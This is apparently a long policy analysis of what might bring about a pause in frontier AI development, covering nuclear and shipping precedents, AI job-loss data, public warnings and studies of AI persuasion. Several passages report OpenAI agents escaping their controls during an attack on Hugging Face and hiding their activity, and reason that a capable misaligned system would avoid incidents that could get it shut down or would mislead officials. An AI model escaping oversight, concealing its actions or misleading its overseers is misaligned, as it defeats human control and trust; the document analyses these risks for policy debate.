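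Orders for American reactors had collapsed before Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 to 1978, because building costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The accident made reactors slower and more expensive to build, which helped prolong the gap in new construction. But utilities finished many of the reactors already under construction, so the number operating in the United States rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

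Chernobyl was far worse and still did not stop nuclear power worldwide. The number of reactors in operation rose from about 360 at the end of 1985 to more than 410 five years later. France completed over a dozen more, and China began building its first large commercial plant the year after the accident. The Soviet Union kept the other reactors at Chernobyl running, and the last one closed in 2000. Sweden had voted in 1980, after Three Mile Island, to phase out nuclear power by 2010. It closed six of its twelve reactors, then abandoned the phase-out and kept the rest.

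So the nuclear accidents had lasting effects mainly where nuclear power was already unprofitable or voters had alternatives. Frontier AI is in a much stronger commercial position than American reactors were in 1979. Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, investors put a record $81 billion into Anthropic's initial public offering.

The convention that followed the Titanic lasted for different reasons. Lifeboats cost little compared with a ship, every shipping line had to carry them, and an official in any port could count them. The First World War prevented the 1914 version from taking full effect, but governments adopted a new one in 1929 and have updated the rules since, while shipbuilders remained free to build larger and faster ships.

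The nuclear reporting treaty also required little of governments. The Soviet Union said nothing about Chernobyl for two days, until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Five months later, governments agreed to tell each other promptly about such accidents. The AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing is the same kind of measure. After a disaster, governments find it much easier to agree on warnings and safety equipment than to give up the technology.

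The 1937 Hindenburg fire, which killed 36 people, helped to end passenger airship travel almost everywhere. But airplanes were about to replace airships anyway, whereas frontier AI has no obvious safer substitute that would bring the same profits and military advantages.

### Could a worse incident bring a pause?

The 2026 events suggest that an incident would be more likely to bring about a pause if the harm were as visible as November's and the blame as clear as July's. This could happen if agents from a well-known developer shut down hospital and payment systems in several countries, hundreds of people died, and the developer's own records proved what had happened. Chinese and American leaders might both be frightened, and each would know that the other was. Dozens of Republicans might then vote for a halt, and Trump might want one himself.

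This is the best argument for expecting a pause to follow a disaster. It faces three difficulties.

Such an incident might come too late. OpenAI released the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026 and named its first "Critical" model about seven months later, on September 1. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as quickly as it passed the oil spill law after the Exxon Valdez, and most of it took effect 18 months later, that would be nearly three years after the incident. A frightened president could act much sooner, but inspectors would still need a verification system, which might take one to two years to prepare. A disaster small enough to survive might also never happen, because a capable system working against its developers would have good reason to avoid anything that might get it shut down. Some of the agents in July already tried to hide what they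 had done.

People might also blame one company or country. After Chernobyl, Western governments could say that the reactor had a dangerous Soviet design and theirs were different. American officials would probably react the same way to a disaster caused by a Chinese model, and call it a reason to stay ahead. Blaming one company would be harder now than it was in July, because several developers have had similar incidents, but each could still promise to fix its own security.

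Finally, a disaster might speed up military AI. A government whose hospitals had just been attacked would want better AI to defend them, and AI that can find security flaws is useful for attack as well as defense. The first response to the dangers of 2026 followed this pattern. June's executive order asked for earlier access to powerful models, and OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities to selected testers and defenders first. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the attacker were a foreign state, or if nobody could tell whether it was, the pressure to build more AI would be even stronger.

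A pause after a disaster is still possible, but the disaster would have to be bad enough to frighten rival governments, clear enough that they agreed on the cause, and early enough to leave them time to respond. An incident could easily fail to meet one of these conditions.

### The case for not waiting

Both reactor accidents followed earlier incidents that people could have learned from. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power and nobody was hurt. Eighteen months later, the same kind of fault started the meltdown at Three Mile Island. In 1975 an accident near Leningrad revealed problems in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, but Soviet secrecy kept Chernobyl's operators from learning enough about the accident.

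The attack on Hugging Face may be a similar warning. OpenAI's agents escaped their controls, coordinated in large numbers and hid some of their activity, and OpenAI didn't notice for a week. A future attack on a hospital might involve the same failures. Waiting to act until people die would add political pressure, but governments would then write rules in a panic, and engineers might learn little that they could not learn from July's records.

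One objection to a ten-year halt is that it would cost far more than a narrow technical fix. Nobody died in the incidents of 2026, and experts draw opposite conclusions from the evidence. If a government stopped a trillion-dollar industry over them and the danger turned out to be exaggerated, voters might not believe the next warning.

That is a strong objection to imposing a long pause now, unless one already thinks catastrophe is likely. It is a much weaker objection to preparing for a pause. Congress could authorize the commerce secretary to issue emergency halt orders, and researchers could finish the devices needed to verify compliance with a pause. Neither step requires anyone to stop training, and both would take much longer than a government would have after a disaster.

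## Job losses

Most voters have a job or depend on someone who does, while few will ever encounter a rogue AI agent. A worker replaced by software, or the parents of a graduate who can't find work, can want the government to act without believing in superintelligence. If enough people were in that position, AI could become the issue that decides their vote. The incidents of 2026 have not clearly had that effect.

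### What the employment data show

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. According to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, the unemployment rate dipped to 4 percent, and wages were 3 percent higher than a year earlier. The job loss is not statistically significant, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) sets the threshold for a monthly change at about 122,000. Professional and business services, where AI might be expected to replace people early, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026.

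Young workers have fared worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees and ranked occupations by how far AI could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose 10 percent in the rest. The more exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022).

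The Indian Express headline *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) is misleading, because employment in that group fell 11 percent and the rest of the 19 percent gap comes from growth elsewhere. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier, and there is no comparable gap for experienced workers. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had.

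Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder when everyone is at home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI were largely the ones people could do from home. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When the study tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI often became too small to distinguish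 from zero.

Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, which is evidence against AI as the cause. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors still find a gap after controlling for remote work, and it was still widening in mid-2026. That fits AI better than remote work, because AI was improving rapidly by then and the big shift to remote work was years old. Both may well have contributed.

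In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used official survey data to study unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Graduate unemployment is normally highest in those months, and it should have spiked if AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. They got the same result when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

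This finding is compatible with the 19 percent gap. A graduate who can't get a programming job and waits tables instead is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. According to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Underemployment, which broadly means working in a job that doesn't need a degree, was 42 percent.

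### Why slow losses make a weak alarm

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026), a survey of managers at 1,435 German firms, found that managers expect AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, especially at entry level. If they are right, many of the job losses will be hard to see, because nobody reports on jobs that companies decided not to advertise. Unlike a dismissed worker, who knows when it happened and can blame someone, a graduate whose application goes unanswered can't tell whether the employer bought an AI system, moved the job abroad or had a bad year.

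Employers' explanations for job cuts are unreliable. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the reasons companies give when they announce cuts. Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026) reports that the share blamed on AI rose from 7 percent in January to nearly 40 percent in May. Companies then hardly mentioned AI for three months, until November, when they blamed it for 28 percent of cuts, or about 21,000, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026). AI's capabilities did not fluctuate like that. Companies have a reason to blame AI, since investors may reward a firm for adopting it and punish a firm for losing customers. Fabian Stephany, who co-wrote the German survey, suspects that many companies are using AI as an excuse.

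May's record of 38,579 cuts was small compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month. Total announced cuts from January to November were 41 percent lower than a year earlier.

In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. The survey, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), has not yet been peer reviewed. Three percent of all American workers would be nearly five million people. That is a large group of voters, but they are scattered across the country, and three times as many workers think AI has helped their careers.

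Slow job losses can eventually change policy. By one well-known estimate, competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. Economists argued for years about how much of the decline in manufacturing was due to trade, and the United States did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018. If the response to AI job losses took as long, a pause would probably come too late to prevent much.

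### What a sudden shock would look like

A sudden rise in unemployment would be much harder to ignore. When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within weeks. The table compares the latest figures with rough, illustrative thresholds for a similar shock from AI.

| Indicator | Latest evidence | Sign of a sudden AI shock |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0 percent in November | A rise of half a point within a few months, or about 850,000 people |
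| Unemployment among people over 25 with degrees | 2.6 percent in October | More than 5 percent, about the peak after the 2008 financial crisis |
| Experienced workers in exposed occupations | No gap like the one for young workers | Their employment falls too |
| How firms reduce staff | Mostly by hiring fewer beginners | Mass layoffs at many firms in the same months |
| Output and profits | Not a useful sign while employment is steady | They hold up while employment falls, unlike in most recessions |

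The first row alone would look like an ordinary recession. Rising unemployment among experienced graduates combined with healthy profits would point to AI, but officials would need several months of data to be confident. A recession with other causes could also hide AI's effect, because firms often automate when they are already cutting costs. Politicians might act before economists agree, and if a few famous companies replaced most of their office staff in one month, that could frighten voters before the statistics changed.

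### What worried workers want

Far more people fear that AI will cause job losses than have lost a job to it. In August 2025 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Slashdot's *Is AI Really to Blame for High Unemployment Among Recent Graduates?* (2026) cites an April survey by the jobs site ZipRecruiter in which 47 percent of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

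In 2017, the Pew Research Center asked American adults in more detail what they wanted done. Eighty-five percent favored limiting machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy work, and 58 percent thought there should be limits on how many jobs a business could automate, even if machines were better and cheaper. Sixty percent supported a guaranteed income if machines took over most human jobs, though Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to support it. The survey predates modern chatbots and described a hypothetical future, so the exact percentages may have changed. These policies would affect how businesses use machines and who gets the money, but they wouldn't stop anyone from inventing better machines.

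### What labor pressure has won

Policies that respond to workers' concerns have followed the same pattern.

| Measure | Example | Status | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human must decide on dismissals | EU directive on work through apps | Member states had until December 2, 2026 to adopt it | None |
| No discipline or dismissal by software alone | California's "No Robo Bosses" bill | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 | None |
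| Limits on data centers | Moratorium bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Proposed in 2026 | Would slow the growth of compute, but existing sites could keep training |
| Disclosure of layoffs due to automation | A checkbox on New York State's layoff notices | In use since 2025 | None |
| Retraining and income support | US Trade Adjustment Assistance, for people who lost jobs to imports | Closed to new applicants in 2022 | None |

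The data-center bill comes closest to a pause, and it divides workers. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that construction firms had added 95,000 jobs in 2026 and factories 101,000, partly because of the data-center boom. Electricians and builders would lose work as soon as a halt began, but the office workers it might protect could not be sure their jobs had ever been at risk.

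Labor pressure might not stop AI development, because the government could compensate displaced workers instead. It did this with trade. President Kennedy introduced Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to win support for lower tariffs, and the program compensated some of the workers who lost out so that trade could keep growing.

American dockworkers have won some of the strongest limits on automation. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents about 45,000 of them, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their contract, which members ratified in February 2025, runs until September 2030. It bars port employers from introducing fully automated equipment, which works without any human involvement. Employers may introduce partly automated equipment under agreed procedures, but must provide jobs alongside it, including an extra worker for each new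 partly automated crane of certain kinds. The contract also raises wages by 62 percent over six years.

In December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump publicly supported the union on automation, but he has since refused to slow AI. Politicians who would reject a pause can evidently still support protecting particular jobs.

But few workers have as much power as the dockworkers, who could block much of the country's trade and whose employers can't move a port abroad. Young people who haven't been hired have no union and can't strike. And the contract restricts only what employers install on the docks, so engineers can still develop better automated cranes and ports in other countries can buy them.

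### Would a pause save jobs?

Job losses happen when businesses deploy finished AI systems. Most pause designs leave those systems in use, so a company could keep replacing staff with the same model throughout a ten-year pause. If firms typically take three years to reorganize around a new model, a pause that began in early 2027 would make little difference to employment until 2030. Voters angry about job losses would still see unemployment rising at the 2028 presidential election, despite the pause.

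A pause might even speed up the first job losses. Developers who could no longer train new models would have a strong reason to sell their idle computing capacity cheaply, and cheaper AI would give employers more reason to replace people. The hardwired pause would go further by switching chip factories to chips made for running existing models.

The best reply is that a pause would protect the jobs that current AI cannot do. Rost and Stephany asked some managers about standardized tasks and others about tasks that needed judgment and knowledge of the business. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new employee. If that reluctance reflects the limits of today's models, better models would remove it. Over ten years, a pause might save many more jobs than were lost early on despite it, and it would give schools and governments time to adjust.

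The argument that a pause would prevent future job losses is sound if frontier progress would otherwise continue quickly, but it is hard to make to voters who have just lost their jobs. A tax on automation or a limit on layoffs would address these voters' own losses, while a pause would only protect other people later. A US pause would also have to keep American businesses from using better foreign models, or jobs would be lost anyway.

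Advocates could deal with the mismatch by combining a pause with measures workers want. A bill might stop frontier training, restrict automated dismissals and fund income support. A broader bill would attract more supporters, but also more opponents, because businesses that only use AI would have a reason to join the developers in fighting it. Advocates would also risk Congress passing the worker protections and dropping the pause.

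### When governments need the money

Large job losses would hurt public finances as well as workers. Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If AI shifted income from wages to company profits, the government would collect less from workers just as more of them needed help. The government could tax the profits that automation brings, but it would then rely on AI companies to pay for the benefits of the people their products had displaced.

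That dependence can lead governments to protect an industry, as it did with tobacco. In 1998 the largest US cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years to settle claims over the cost of treating smokers. Five years later an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal in another case, and the company warned that it might not be able to make its next payment to the states. Dozens of states that had opposed the industry then asked the court to reduce the bond.

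Governments that relied on AI revenue would have a similar reason to protect AI companies. Their reliance would be a bigger obstacle to limits on automation than to a halt in training, because existing models would keep earning taxable profits during a pause. But a government that had promised displaced workers a growing income might need AI profits to grow too. The longer it waited to stop frontier development, the more voters would depend on that income.

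## Arguments and warnings, including those made by AI systems

Arguments could bring about a pause before AI causes any deaths or job losses. Prominent scientists have been warning about AI since 2023. AI systems are also now better than skilled humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. So far, warnings have led governments to study and test AI, but not to stop frontier training.

### What public warnings have changed

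In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It was easier to sign than the open letter from March 2023 because it didn't call for a pause in AI development.

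Governments took some action that autumn. President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025, but both institutes still exist under new names. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so it is hard to know how much of the governments' action the statement caused.

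Public concern also rose in 2023 and then leveled off. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. In 2025 it was 50 percent, despite two more years of warnings.

Resignations have mainly made it easier for other employees to speak. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, said he left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. When he left in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize the company, even though he expected to lose his stock. After journalists reported on such promises, OpenAI released most former employees from them. A 2025 California law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

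Jacob Coxon reached a much larger audience when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. His post drew more than 125 million views. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days later, but he gave other reasons for changing his mind.

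The following week, Hinton told members of Congress that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to establish safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had invited both parties to the private briefing. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reports that nearly everyone who came was a Democrat and John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican. Kennedy said even a 1 percent chance of AI endangering humanity was worth taking seriously, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution. He also tried to rush his own "kill switch" bill through the Senate, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it.

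Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence a week after the briefing, but Semafor had reported his plans beforehand. Hinton was mostly talking to people who already agreed with him.

### The intelligence explosion paper

On September 28, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gave policymakers a more detailed argument. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress in months or less.

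Once AI systems can do expert research at about today's running costs, they argue, one company's chips could do the work of millions of top researchers. Those systems would develop better software, which would make the automated workforce larger and more capable, and the cycle would repeat. The main factor working against this is that new ideas get harder to find.

A number called r measures which force is stronger. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster than today within about 18 months of full automation.

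They concede that the data are limited, that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent an explosion, and that training runs can take three months or more. Tadepalli's estimate, described earlier, was also borderline. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part, so skeptical officials can still cite a famous scientist.

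The paper asks governments to make companies report how far they have automated research, to develop ways to slow that research, and to prepare for the consequences. It also warns that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favored one. It does not call for a decades-long pause, and a senator who accepted the whole argument could reasonably vote for Amodei's pacing law instead. To prefer a long pause, the senator would also have to believe that alignment will take decades and that China would keep the agreement.

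### Do arguments about AI risk change minds?

Arguments and warnings can change what people say in a survey. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, some participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat. Those readers became more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. But participants still worried much more about the immediate harms, and the experiments do not show whether the added concern lasted.

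People who have studied the question are harder to persuade. The Forecasting Research Institute published a project in 2024 in which 22 experts and skilled forecasters spent weeks discussing why they disagreed about AI, but neither the worried group nor the skeptics moved much toward the other's view. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

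Experts sometimes change their minds. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. In September he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". But experts who follow the field closely respond to new evidence as well as to arguments, and most legislators do not have time to follow it that closely.

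### Why warnings from AI companies divide people

When the head of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, some listeners conclude that he means it, because he is inviting regulation of his own business, while others think he would stop if he meant it. The warning also advertises his product as immensely powerful, and critics such as David Sacks see it as a bid for protection from competitors.

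Coxon says people at Anthropic understand the danger but feel they have to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He also says executives express more fear in private than in public. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but some employees have confirmed the general point. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, though he does not think current models could do it.

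A warning is more convincing when the speaker gives something up to make it. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Hinton gave up a senior job at Google in 2023 to speak freely. These sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere experts can be wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still need radiologists.

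### AI against champion debaters

AI systems can also make the arguments themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it than people did.

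| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice; typically 10,000 earlier conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
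| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, but none of the individual debaters or laypeople clearly did better than AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person.

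AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes other experiments in which facts also mattered more than tailoring the message to the listener, though studies of tailoring have had mixed results.

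Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had talked to AI were no longer measurably more generous.

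### From a conversation to a government's policy

These results don't show that an AI system could talk a government into a pause. The participants were paid volunteers who heard one side of an issue. In a real campaign over a pause, voters would hear both sides, and most would not sit through a 14-minute conversation. A president also has to consider allies, donors and China, and has advisers who can check what an AI system claims.

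Most Americans already tell pollsters they would accept slower AI development, so persuading more of them would achieve little unless they also cared enough to vote on the issue. The donation experiment is the most relevant because it measured an action, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

The study suggests that campaigns could soon have a tireless and knowledgeable AI advocate for each voter willing to talk. Repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

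### The hope for trusted AI forecasters

The *AI 2040* scenario describes a different political role for AI, in which today's forecasting tools develop into a wide range of AI advisers that voters, journalists and politicians use to predict a policy's effects. According to Astral Codex Ten, the hope is that trustworthy systems could convince people that the policies they recommend will go well and that the alternatives might end in mass poverty or worse.

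For example, an official could ask several systems how likely a major AI disaster would be by 2035 with a pause and without one. The systems would also answer thousands of questions about events in the next few months. Officials could score each of those answers by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event happened, a 90 percent forecast would score 0.01 and a 50 percent forecast would score 0.25. Officials would put the most trust in the systems with the lowest average scores.

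In the scenario, these advisers help supply the political will for reforms in the 2030s, once the deal with China is in place. Their advice does not explain the deal itself, which depends on the assumption that the American president is wise. A pause in the next few years would need trusted advisers much sooner.

Opponents of a pause could also use the same AI systems, and would probably have more money to spend on them. An AI system that gives accurate advice might predict that a pause would fail, which would be useful to know but would not help the campaign for one.

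The companies that sell AI advisers would have a stake in what those advisers say about a pause. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. A company could bias a model without making it lie, for instance by having it dwell on the medical benefits that a pause would delay. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo proposes making companies disclose exactly what values they train into their models, much as food makers list ingredients, and having many equivalent models compete. Plan A would require this disclosure, but governments would have to agree to the plan first. Until then, outside researchers could ask each model to argue for and against a pause and compare the quality of the arguments.

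People may also distrust an AI system's advice about whether to restrict it. A system that argues against a pause may seem to be protecting itself, and if it argues for one, critics can say that a worried developer trained it to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling messages as AI-written does not make them less persuasive, but that does not settle how people react when the message is about the AI system's own future. The distrust would be partly justified, because a misaligned system might use its skill to mislead the officials deciding whether to trust it.

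Finally, Beijing would have little reason to trust advice from an American AI system. A Chinese system that reached the same conclusion would help, but less so if its developers had trained it on the American system's answers.

### What would make an argument decisive?

The Montreal Protocol shows how a scientific warning can prevail over the objections of a profitable industry. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, and American satellite data confirmed it.

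Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while research planes were still gathering evidence that chlorine from CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The first version only cut production of the main CFCs by half. In early March 1988 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On March 15 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over populated regions, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990.

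DuPont promised in the 1970s to stop production if reputable evidence showed that its products were dangerous, which gave scientists a standard to meet. Amodei made a similar promise for Anthropic but did not say what evidence would count.

The quantity r may be the closest thing AI has to an ozone measurement. Skeptics could recalculate it from shared data, and a value clearly above 1 would be strong evidence that automated research could lead to runaway progress. But AI companies hold most of the data, so Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI researchers. Ozone readings recorded damage that had already happened, whereas r would only help predict how fast AI might improve, not whether it would be safe.

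Evidence about safety would have to come from experiments that others can repeat. If a model passed every standard safety test while hiding a harmful goal, and teams in both the United States and China reproduced the result with their own models, it would be much harder to dismiss than an accident at one company. It still might not persuade everyone. Participants in the 2024 forecasting project looked for evidence that could appear by 2030 and bring the two groups closer together. They expected one of the best candidates to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap.

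Agreement between Chinese and American scientists would address the suspicion that a pause is a trick by one side. Some agreement already exists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. But companies can claim to comply while AI does most of the work, as long as a person approves it. September's intelligence explosion paper lists no Chinese institutions as affiliations, though it has a Chinese translation. A joint assessment would carry more weight if both governments chose the scientists and both countries' companies gave them data.

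A good forecasting record would also make a warning more credible. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who has worked with Kokotajlo, credits him with "eerie accuracy" about AI from 2021 to 2025. Kokotajlo told the Senate in September that there was about a 50 percent chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. Dozens of such forecasts on related milestones could show whose judgment deserves attention, though a single one proves little.

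No record can directly test a forecast of extinction. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction over the next decade at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and an official thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the official's confidence in the second expert should rise only from 50 to 52 percent. If governments adopted a pause, nobody could check the forecasts of what would have happened without it.
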